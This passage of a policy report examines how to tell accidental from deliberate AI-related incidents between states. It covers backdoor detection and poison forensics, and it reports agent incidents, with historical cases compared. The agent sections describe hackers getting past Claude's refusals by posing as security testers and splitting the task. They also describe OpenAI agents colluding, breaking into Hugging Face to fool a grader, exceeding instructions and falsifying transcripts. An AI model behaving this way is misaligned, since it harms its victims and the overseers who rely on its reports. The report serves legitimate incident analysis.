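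*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what poisoners can hide. If a training procedure can teach a model to recognize a trigger from labeled examples, a defender can run the same procedure on similar examples and learn the same rule. A defender with full access to the model needs no more examples than the attacker used. After a single missile launch, however, the defender has only one example. The proof also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists or identifying who planted it.

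### Searching the model

Practical detectors do work on some models. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a program called TrojAI in which teams competed to tell clean models from backdoored ones. According to Reese and colleagues, two approaches emerged. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models, when the investigator has comparable models for reference. *Trigger inversion* works backward from the model to find an input pattern that changes its answer. It was arguably more successful, but it takes far more computing.

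Neither would be easy to use on the patrol boat. Detectors built for one kind of AI often failed on another, and a navy's classifier may have no similar models to compare it with. The program found no way to be certain that a backdoor had been completely removed. Large language models were even harder to check, because there are too many possible inputs to search. One recent scanner samples random text from a suspect model to see whether it repeats any poisoned training data it memorized. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 samples from a test model was related to its backdoor.

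### Tracing a mistake back to its data

Investigators of an incident, unlike testers, have the input on which the model failed. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) uses that input to search for the training data responsible. The method divides the data into two groups according to how each item affects the model's weights. It then makes the model approximately "unlearn" one group and tests the input again. If the model makes the same mistake at least as confidently as before, that group was not responsible and the method sets it aside. It repeats this with the remaining data until it can remove nothing more.

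Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, including image recognition and malware detection, at least 98.4% of the items the method flagged were poison (its *precision*), and it found at least 96.8% of the poison (its *recall*). In one test, attackers had poisoned 10% of a collection of 50,000 images. The method found about 4,945 of the 5,000 poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 25 clean ones, each of which could cast suspicion on an innocent supplier.

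The method can also help distinguish poisoning from other causes. When an unpoisoned model makes a mistake, unlearning either group should alter the mistake, since the model's behavior depends on all its data. Shan and colleagues tested the method on ordinary errors and on errors they induced with misleading input, and it attributed none of them to poisoning. They did not specifically test honest labeling mistakes. If an annotator had mistakenly labeled 300 cutters as missile boats, the method would probably flag those images too, because they affect the model just as poison would.

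Newer methods extend tracing to other kinds of AI. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a way to trace a language model's bad answer to poisoned examples used in its final training, with nearly 100% precision when 5% of the examples were poisoned. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes a similar method for models that complete code. That method missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned examples and, in one test, wrongly flagged 40 of 80,000 clean ones.

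*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that comes closer to identifying a culprit. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model while each keeps its own data, as allied navies might. The method traces a misclassified input to the participants who caused the error. However, it identifies only a participant's system, which someone else may have hacked.

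For other models, investigators need *data provenance*, records of where each item came from and who handled it. If the suspect images all passed through one labeling company in the same week, investigators know where to look next. Shan and colleagues say nobody should assign blame without such records and human confirmation. They also warn of a "false flag" attack, in which someone crafts a misclassification so that the method implicates an innocent data supplier. Keeping provenance records accurate and safe from tampering was still an open problem when they wrote.

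### What a foreign investigator could obtain

The methods differ greatly in the access they require. The last column of the table is a judgment about the patrol boat case.

| Method | What it requires | Could the frigate's government get it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing with chosen inputs | A working copy of the model | Perhaps, if it captures the boat or the owner permits tests |
| Weight analysis | The weights, preferably with comparable models for reference | Perhaps the weights, but probably not the comparable models |
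| Trigger inversion | The weights and a lot of computing power | Perhaps, if it captures the boat |
| Kaneko's reconstruction | The full model and many examples with and without the trigger | Very unlikely after one incident |
| Poison Forensics | The model, the training procedure, all the training data and the exact input | Only with the owner's full cooperation |
| Provenance records | Logs from the owner and its data suppliers | Only from the owner and those suppliers |

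A boat that must work without a radio link has to carry its model on board, so capturing the boat could expose the model's weights unless the owner had encrypted them. But a boat that fires a missile from a distance will normally return to base, so the victim would have only a damaged frigate and pieces of the missile to examine. Even a captured boat would not contain the training data.

The owner can run all these methods, but the rival would distrust the results, as it would the boat's logs, because the owner could have swapped the dataset or added poisoned images to support a claim of sabotage. The owner could reduce this suspicion by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of its training data with a third party before deploying the boat. The fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match the data if anyone later changed even one image. The rival's investigators would still have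 to see the images to check them against the fingerprint, and seeing them would reveal how well the owner can recognize the rival's ships.

### Tampering, culprit and aim

Even with full access, investigators would have to establish separately whether someone tampered with the model, who did it and what they wanted. They have the best chance of establishing the tampering. If they find 300 images with the same odd mark and the same wrong label, and the model stops misreading cutters once they retrain it without those images, they can be fairly sure that someone planted a backdoor. As with Stuxnet, a pattern this specific would be very hard to explain as an accident.

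Finding the culprit is harder, partly because much time may have passed. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), the legal scholar Samuel White describes poisoning as mainly a peacetime activity, carried out long before anyone uses the system in war. By then the labeling company may have closed or lost its records. Investigators could at best learn from the data where the poison came in. They would need spies, intercepted messages or a confession to connect it to a government.

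Evidence of poisoning may also reveal little about what the poisoner intended. Articles of War's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* proposes that the United States protect its forces by secretly corrupting the training data of rivals' military AI, so that it misclassifies American equipment. But a corrupted model might also mistake some other country's ship for a target and fire on it. White adds that military and civilian organizations reuse and share datasets, so poison meant for one system can end up in another. In either case, deliberate tampering would have caused deaths that the poisoner did not intend.

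Proof of tampering would not clear the boat's owner either. A government planning a deniable operation could plant a backdoor in its own boat, trigger it when a rival's ship came near, and invite investigators to find it.

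## AI agents that broke into outside systems, 2025-2026

The Stuxnet worm matched one Iranian plant so closely that investigators could be sure someone had built it for sabotage. That inference was safe in 2010, when only people planned break-ins. It is less safe now that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves) can plan them too. In 2025, according to the AI company Anthropic, hackers sponsored by the Chinese state used such agents for espionage. In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, another American AI company, broke into an AI-sharing platform and an Australian government website, although nobody had told them to. Both systems were civilian and no weapon was involved, but the incidents are relevant here because OpenAI's records contain evidence of what the agents were trying to do, which the victims could not have learned from the break-ins alone.

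### Espionage under human direction

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, against organizations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of break-ins.

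Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence it worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. People also chose the targets, authorized the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to keep. The hackers got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defenses and by splitting the operation into tasks that each looked harmless.

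The human approvals are the best evidence that the campaign was deliberate. Anthropic could see them because the hackers were using its service, but the victims could not have. A state running its own model on its own computers would leave no such record with an outsider. Even Anthropic's record needs careful reading, because the hackers' instructions, taken at face value, describe an authorized security test.

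The approvals show that people directed the campaign but not which government they worked for. Anthropic did not publish the evidence behind its attribution to China. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalog of hacking operations, uses more cautious wording, calling the group a "likely China nexus" actor. China's government says that it opposes hacking and denies sponsoring it. It would presumably say so whether or not it was involved, so its denial, like the patrol boat owner's press statement, is weak evidence.

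### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified flaw. An estimated 30 to 40% of the targets were, by mistake, impossible to break into that way, and agents assigned these targets began looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal software store. About 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform AI researchers use to share models and data. The attack escalated on July 11, and Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI did not notice until well after Hugging Face had contained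 the threat.

The first explanations of the agents' behavior were incomplete. According to The Decoder, OpenAI initially reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. In late July, a section of a Fortune article (2026) was headed "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task."

### How outsiders studied the agents' motives

OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine its records, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its written reasoning, the text a model generates while working out what to do next.

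Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published their findings in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They concluded that all or nearly all the agents involved had started with ExploitGym tasks, whose instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. They found no sign that a person had directed the agents to Hugging Face.

An AI model classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. A motive here means a purpose stated in an agent's written reasoning, and an agent could have several. Of the 100, 97 showed an interest in the program that would grade them, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The main motive was learning about the grader for around 60% and finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%.

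The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have just submitted the answers. Investigators at Hugging Face could not have guessed this motive from the intrusion alone.

Many agents recognized that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

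The break-in was an accident in the sense that nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted it. But the agents pursued a goal, divided up the work and often wrote that they were exceeding their instructions, which made the break-in more like a local commander acting without approval than a navigation fault. Victims can therefore no longer treat signs of planning as good evidence that a person planned the break-in.

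### What the investigation could not settle

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behavior arose in training. The last omission would matter a great deal in a dispute between states, because a government could train a model to attack and then truthfully show that nobody had instructed it to.

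The researchers' records were also incomplete, covering by their estimate a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified entries, because agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. All the falsified entries the researchers found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The agents did not seem interested in altering their written reasoning, apparently because they thought the grader would not read it. The reasoning may therefore be more trustworthy than the record of what the agents did.

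The three researchers had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents involved. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the model behind the other 95%, an internal research prototype that OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so they could not test whether it would behave the same way again.

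OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they disclose. They also acknowledge that they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future when making some drafting decisions.

These conditions were tolerable because hardly anyone suspected OpenAI of ordering the attack, so the researchers did not need to search executives' messages or ask who had designed the test and why. A rival government would start with those questions, and investigators could not answer them from the agents' transcripts alone.

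### The Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government health body, it entered the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

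OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. On September 10, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after finding it, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email, so the Australian government was responsible for some of the delay.

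Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), but he did not accuse the company of spying. In its press release, the government referred to "a rogue AI agent" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*). The government commissioned a review and published its 18 recommendations, but not its findings. Outsiders therefore have much less evidence about this agent's reasoning than about that of the Hugging Face agents, and the public case that nobody intended the breach depends mostly on OpenAI's word. Australia could accept that account because an American company had little to gain from stealing Medicare statistics.

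### If the target had been a military network

Suppose the agents, which operated much as a competent intelligence service would, had broken into a Chinese military network instead of Hugging Face. China's defenders would have seen an intruder using stolen credentials, spreading between machines and copying private data. They might have noticed that it gave malicious files harmless descriptions and tried to get around automated security checks. The agents also worked partly from another organization's cloud system, which they had hacked, so the trail would not have led straight back to OpenAI.

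| | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face, 2026 | Medicare portal, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the victim could observe | Scouting, stolen credentials, copied data | Stolen credentials, spread between machines, copied data | Commands run on a server, files read |
| Who chose the target | People | Agents | An agent |
| What people had asked for | Break-ins, presented to Claude as security tests | Solutions to hacking exercises | Research on medical spending |
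| Who held the best evidence of intent | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |

In September 2026, American and Chinese experts from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). The evidence in the Hugging Face case took far longer to appear. OpenAI reportedly took about a week to notice the attack, and Wijk and colleagues published their findings six weeks after it ended.

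An honest owner could make things worse by answering quickly. If Beijing had called Washington on July 12, American officials would have said, sincerely, that they knew of no American operation. When the intruder later turned out to be American, Beijing might have concluded that they had lied. Beijing would then have heard the explanation change from stealing solutions to studying a grader, much as Iran did with the American account of the captured drone. It would have been safer for an official to say only "we did not order this, and we are checking whether any system of ours is involved."

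Automated defenses could leave less time to judge whether an incident is an accident or an attack. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, one of the experts in the dialogue, worries that one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity on its own and that the other country might mistake that response for an attack. In the civilian case, Hugging Face also used AI models to fight the intrusion.

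Melanie Sisson, whose scheme of AI crises appeared in the first section, proposes that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on another country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. This rule would restrain governments, but it would not by itself stop agents like OpenAI's, which did things their instructions already excluded. If both countries had accepted the rule and built technical barriers to enforce it, however, investigators could check after an incident whether the barriers had failed or someone had removed them.

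### The "rogue AI" alibi

A government caught hacking a rival could say that its AI had acted alone. The incidents of 2026 have made this excuse much more believable, and the government would not have to name a guilty officer. But it would be admitting that it cannot control its own systems. The excuse also may not prevent retaliation, since the experts surveyed by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg were less forgiving of deadly accidents when AI was involved.

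A government could make the excuse of an accident partly true by giving agents an ambitious task, weak restrictions and a connection to a rival's network, then waiting for them to break in. Accurate transcripts would show that the agents chose the target themselves. OpenAI created somewhat similar conditions by mistake, with impossible tasks and a shared software store. To tell a deliberate setup from a mistake, investigators would have to find out who set up the agents' environment and why.

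The agents' other targets could also help show whether the attack was an accident. Uncontrolled agents should sometimes break into systems that no spy would care about, and earlier in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, according to Fortune (2026). This supports the claim of accident. But OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it, so outsiders have reason to doubt that it would volunteer information about other incidents.

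Complete logs would be hard to forge convincingly because they would have to match the victim's own records, which the forger could not fully see. Wijk and colleagues made a simple check of this kind. Their transcripts show agents losing access to Hugging Face at about the time the company says it cut them off. A rival could make the check much stronger by demanding the logs before revealing what its own defenders had recorded.

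Outside investigators add credibility only if the accused does not control what they see. OpenAI was fairly generous with its records, but it still decided the scope and could make redactions. A defense ministry would probably withhold much more. For an incident between the United States and China, the victim would want its own experts on the team, or at least experts from a country that both sides trusted.

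Shutting the model down is sensible, but a spy who has finished would lose little by doing the same. A shutdown can also remove useful evidence, as it did when OpenAI locked away its prototype. It would be better to stop the model and preserve a copy for investigators to run in an isolated replica of the original setup. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the Hugging Face attack. A tendency that strong should reappear in repeated runs, and it would be suspicious if it didn't. The test would not be conclusive, because a dishonest owner could hand over a model retrained to misbehave.

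A notice from an AI agent's owner is much stronger evidence that an intrusion was accidental if the owner sends it before the victim complains. Suppose a government starts with a 20% suspicion that an intrusion was deliberate, and that owners report half of the accidental intrusions their victims have missed but only 2% of the deliberate ones. A report then lowers the suspicion to about 1%. If the victim finds the intruder first, 90% of innocent owners and 60% of guilty ones might blame a rogue agent, so that claim would lower the suspicion only to about 14%.

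A late notice is weaker evidence of innocence than a prompt one, because after three months a spy may have copied everything useful and would lose less by confessing. If 10% of guilty owners would confess at that point, a late notice lowers the probability that the breach was deliberate to about 5%. OpenAI therefore deserves some credit for telling Australia about the Medicare breach, which Australia had missed. However, it sent its email only days after news of the wiki incident appeared, and it may have feared that the Medicare breach would come out too.

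An 83-day delay can also compromise the evidence, because the owner has time to edit its logs and the victim may delete old records that it has no reason to keep. OpenAI took eight weeks to discover the breach, which is mainly evidence of poor monitoring. The four weeks it then took to report the breach are harder to excuse, and in a military case a rival would want to know what the owner was doing during that time. An official channel for AI incidents would at least keep such a notice out of a public inbox.

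### Whether a state answers for a company's agent

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general principles of state responsibility in 2001, long before AI agents existed. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces and agencies, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. It is normally not responsible for the conduct of private companies unless they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, exercise governmental powers, or do something the state later adopts as its own.

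Under these principles, a state would find it hard to avoid responsibility by blaming an agent that its military runs. Courts have not yet ruled on such a case, but the unit that launched the agent is part of the state, and a state is responsible even when an officer disobeys orders. Intent would still matter politically and under legal rules that depend on it.

No public evidence suggests that the US government instructed or controlled the private company's agents that entered the Medicare portal, so the United States would probably not be responsible for the breach under these rules. Responsibility would be less clear if a company were testing hacking agents under a defense contract. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that financing and equipping an armed group did not make a state responsible for everything the group did. The state had to have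 effective control of the particular operation. A victim would struggle to prove such control, but a rival might assume it without proof.

A state may also be at fault for failing to stop private actors. In 1949 the same court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Governments disagree about how strictly this rule applies to cyber operations, but where it applies, much depends on what the government knew beforehand. OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face attack. The behavior behind the attack had emerged in its research environment in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and on July 4 agents' activity caused an outage in the shared software store. OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the store and restarted on July 7. The American government could say that it knew none of this in July, but it could not easily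 claim ignorance after a similar attack today.

Australia is approaching the problem through its own law. Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). The government has also accepted recommendations to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI incidents and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such an offence could let a court judge a company's precautions without deciding what anyone intended or what an agent did. Australia has some leverage to enforce it because OpenAI wants to keep the country's trust and sent its strategy chief to apologize to members of parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). If an American company's agent entered a Chinese military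 network, China could not count on similar cooperation from the company and would probably take its complaint to Washington.

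## Three claims of accident between rivals: an embassy, a missile and a balloon

If China complained to Washington about an intrusion by an American AI agent, American officials would have to persuade Beijing that nobody had intended it. The United States made a similar claim to China in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. India made one to Pakistan in 2022, after an Indian cruise missile landed there, and China made one to the United States in 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted across North America. AI was not central to any of these cases. Each time, the country that owned the weapon or balloon soon admitted it, so the argument was about intent.

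### The embassy in Belgrade

On the night of May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy. They killed three Chinese journalists and wounded more than 20 people. NATO said the next day that it had hit the wrong building, and President Clinton apologized.

In June the American diplomat Thomas Pickering went to Beijing to explain. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a few hundred meters from the embassy. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, gave Congress the same account in July. It described three failures:

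1. A CIA officer knew the agency's street address but not its coordinates, and estimated them from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets. Soldiers use this technique to find their way on a map. Tenet said it was unsuitable for aiming bombs.
2. The databases that should have marked the site as an embassy still had the embassy at its old address, which it had left in 1996.
3. Reviewers relied on those databases, so they caught neither mistake.

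One intelligence officer doubted that the coordinates were right and told colleagues so before the strike, but nobody stopped it. Tenet also said that this was the only target the CIA had proposed in the campaign.

Many Chinese officials and citizens did not believe this. China's foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, told Pickering that the explanation was unconvincing. American diplomats had visited the new embassy, its location was no secret in Belgrade, and China found it hard to accept that the world's most advanced military had used an old map. Crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing and set fire to the consul's residence in Chengdu. Chinese state media withheld Clinton's apology until May 11, after these attacks. President Jiang Zemin did not take a call from Clinton until May 14.

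Satellite-guided bombs go to whatever coordinates the crew enters, so the precision of the strike showed only that the crew had not missed. Many people took it as proof of intent, but it was not evidence of what the person who chose the coordinates believed was there. A wrong entry in a target list will produce the same kind of evidence whether a person or a computer made it.

In October 1999 the British newspaper The Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken reported that NATO had bombed the embassy on purpose because it was relaying radio signals for the Yugoslav army. Their main sources were unnamed NATO officers, and the American and British governments denied the story. A New York Times investigation published in April 2000 found no evidence of a deliberate attack, but found a longer chain of errors and missed warnings than the American government had described.

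The targeting error is the more likely explanation. The United States needed China's cooperation, or at least its abstention, in the UN Security Council to end the war, and the bombing put that at risk. This argument is stronger against an order from the White House than against an unauthorized decision by a few officers. Neither newspaper published a document that would settle the question.

In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. China said this was not enough and continued to ask for a fuller investigation. The United States had already agreed in July 1999 to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, calling the payment voluntary and not an admission of legal liability. In December 1999 it agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy building, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage protesters had done to American diplomatic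 property.

### The comparison with Minab

Commentators recalled Belgrade after at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab on February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. Iranian state media said 168 people were killed, most of them children. A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

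The reported cause is similar. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report of March 11 on the preliminary findings of a US military investigation. According to those findings, American forces were attacking a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the school building had once been part of that base. Officers at US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that an error in the target list was the probable cause.

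The American response was slower than in 1999. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was unsure who was responsible, according to Hürriyet Daily News. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by the American broadcaster KEYT attributed the later delay to the need to look further into failures that went back years.

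Whether AI contributed is unresolved. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. It said that Anthropic's Claude works with the military's Maven Smart System to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation whose sources were involved in the internal review. They said that military records still labeled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack, and that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. As of October 23, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

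### The missile at Mian Channu

At 6:43 p.m. on March 9, 2022, Pakistan's air force detected a fast object over Sirsa in northern India. It flew toward an Indian firing range, then turned and crossed the border. It spent less than four minutes over Pakistan before it crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50, damaging property but hurting nobody. The object was a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. It can carry a conventional warhead, but Pakistan said this one was unarmed.

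| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| March 9 | The missile lands. India makes no public statement. |
| March 10 | Pakistan's military describes the flight at a press conference and asks India to explain. |
| March 11 | India says that a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance caused an accidental firing. It expresses regret and orders an inquiry. |
| March 12 | Pakistan rejects an internal Indian inquiry as insufficient and demands a joint one. |
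| August 23 | India says that three officers departed from standard procedures, and dismisses them. |
| August 24 | Pakistan calls the finding unsatisfactory and repeats its demand. |

India took two days to admit what had happened, and did so only after Pakistan had made the incident public. India reportedly did not use the hotline between the two armies that evening. A 2005 agreement requires each country to notify the other before testing a ballistic missile, but it does not cover cruise missiles.

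Pakistan reasonably asked India why it had not reported the launch at once, whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism, and why a missile undergoing maintenance had been ready to fire. It also asked whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the missile, in other words, whether the launch was an accident or an unauthorized act.

Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back, but held off because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong. A single missile with no warhead had hit nothing of military value in peacetime. These facts fit an accident much better than an attack, and Pakistan knew most of them before India said anything. They also fit a test of Pakistan's air defenses better than an attack, and the unarmed drones over Poland could likewise have been a test of NATO's.

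India's explanation also changed, from a technical malfunction in March to human error in August. Both would be accidents, and a government that has only just opened an inquiry may be honestly mistaken about the cause. The air force later told a court in Delhi that the crew knew the missiles' combat connectors were attached and failed to prevent the launch. One of the dismissed officers challenged the dismissal, claiming to have been trained only in maintenance. The officer is not reported to have said that anyone ordered the launch.

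Wallin and Reddie (2023) open *Time to Act* with this incident to argue for AI assurance, which means grounds for confidence that an AI system behaves as its designers intended. They reason that close calls like this one may become more common as military targeting and early-warning systems use AI, which is harder to test than ordinary software.

Their proposal has two parts. In the first, rivals would work together on testing methods. Wallin and Reddie think rivals can do this without giving away military advantages, because a technique for testing neural networks in medicine, for example, may also work on networks that analyze intelligence. A state could therefore publish its testing methods without revealing how it builds its systems. They point out that AI companies already publish safety research while keeping their training data and model designs secret. International standards bodies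 could give American and Chinese engineers a place to share safety research in the same way.

The second part is a system for reporting incidents, so that a state could quickly tell others that one of its systems had malfunctioned. One model is the International Atomic Energy Agency's emergency network, which has more than 1,000 users in over 150 countries. A report could also alert other states that their own systems might have the same weakness.

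The BrahMos case supports the second part better than the first. If India's finding is right, people departed from existing procedures, and more testing of the missile's software would not have stopped them. Prompt notice would have helped, since Pakistan had to judge the missile without any word from India. But India already had a telephone line for such notice, so another channel would be useful only if officers had orders to use it before they knew the cause.

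### The balloon

A large Chinese balloon entered American airspace near Alaska's Aleutian Islands on January 28, 2023. It drifted over Canada, re-entered American airspace over Idaho on January 31 and passed over Montana, where the United States keeps some of its nuclear missiles. The Pentagon disclosed it on February 2. China replied the next day that the balloon was a civilian airship for weather research, with limited ability to steer, and that the wind had blown it far off course. China expressed regret for the "unintended entry" and attributed it to *force majeure*, the legal term for an irresistible or unforeseen event beyond a state's control.

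Washington rejected this. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing, and on February 4 an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina. China called that an overreaction. The United States said the balloon carried equipment for collecting communications, and restricted exports to six Chinese organizations it linked to the military's balloon program.

China claimed in its statement that the balloon was for weather research and had entered American airspace unintentionally. The United States continued to reject the first claim but came close to accepting the second. In mid-February the Washington Post reported that American agencies had tracked the balloon from its launch on Hainan island. It had seemed to be heading for the area around Guam before it turned north, and analysts were considering whether unusual winds had carried it over the American mainland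 by accident. In June President Biden said that it had blown off course and that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had not known where it was. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, later said that its motor could not have propelled it against the winds at that altitude. The Pentagon also assessed that the balloon had collected no intelligence while over the United States.

So China's claim of accident was probably true, but the cover story that came with it was probably false. As with the captured American drone in Iran, the false part gave the other side a reason to doubt the rest. Some American officials thought the balloon's operators had tried to take advantage of the situation once the balloon was over Montana. If they did, an accident became a deliberate act partway through the flight, and a single label for the whole incident would be misleading.

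Soon after the shootdown, US defense secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with Wei Fenghe, the Chinese defense minister. China refused. Its defense ministry said that the United States had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation because it had shot down the balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which "may take days if not longer." Junior officers, in her account, have no authority to begin sooner.

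Freeman's explanation also fits 1999, when Jiang took a week to speak to Clinton. It suggests that China may leave the telephone unanswered whether it is the injured party or the one claiming an accident, which is a problem for the 2026 talks on military crisis communication. American officials would therefore be wrong to infer from a few hours of silence that China had ordered whatever had just happened.

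### How the three claims compare

| | Belgrade, 1999 | Mian Channu, 2022 | Balloon, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Admission the next day, full explanation after almost six weeks | Admission after two days, prompted by Pakistan | Explanation six days after entry, prompted by the United States |
| Inquiry | American only, with the results presented in Beijing | Indian only, despite Pakistan's request for a joint one | No Chinese inquiry published; the United States examined the debris |
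| Punishment | One CIA officer dismissed, six reprimanded | Three air force officers dismissed | None announced |
| Compensation | $32.5 million to China, $2.87 million to the United States | None known | None known |
| Cost to the claimant | Damaged embassy and consulates, months of suspended military contacts | Embarrassment, and about $3 million by the Indian government's estimate | A canceled visit, export restrictions, exposure of the balloon program |
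| The victim's view of the claim | Rejected | Never fully accepted | Rejected, then partly accepted |

None of the three states persuaded its rival at the time that the incident was an accident. The United States did the most to settle the matter, with an apology, a detailed account, punishments and money, but its claim was believed least. The harm probably mattered more than the quality of the explanation. American bombs had directly hit China's embassy, a symbol of the country itself, and killed three people. India offered less, and later, but its missile had landed in the countryside and killed nobody.

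Compensation is weak evidence of an accident, since a government that had bombed an embassy on purpose could easily afford $32.5 million to support its story. Punishment is slightly better evidence. A guilty government can find scapegoats, but officers dismissed after following secret orders would have a grievance and something damaging to reveal. The longer dismissed officers stay silent, or complain only about unfair treatment, the more believable the official account becomes. Retiring an AI system is weaker evidence than dismissing officers, because the government doesn't risk the system exposing it afterward.

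A joint inquiry would have provided the best available evidence. A state with something to hide would be much less likely to agree to one, but an innocent India might also have refused, because Pakistani investigators would have learned how it stores and launches its missiles. India's refusal is therefore only slight evidence against it. American investigators were able to examine the balloon's wreckage, including its equipment and motor, because it had come down in American waters. This may be one reason why American officials revised their view of the flight, while Chinese officials never publicly revised their view of the Belgrade embassy bombing.

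### Whether mistaken force is unlawful

Governments that disagree about intent might still agree on what the law requires afterwards. The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, but allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." It does not mention force used by mistake, and there are few precedents.

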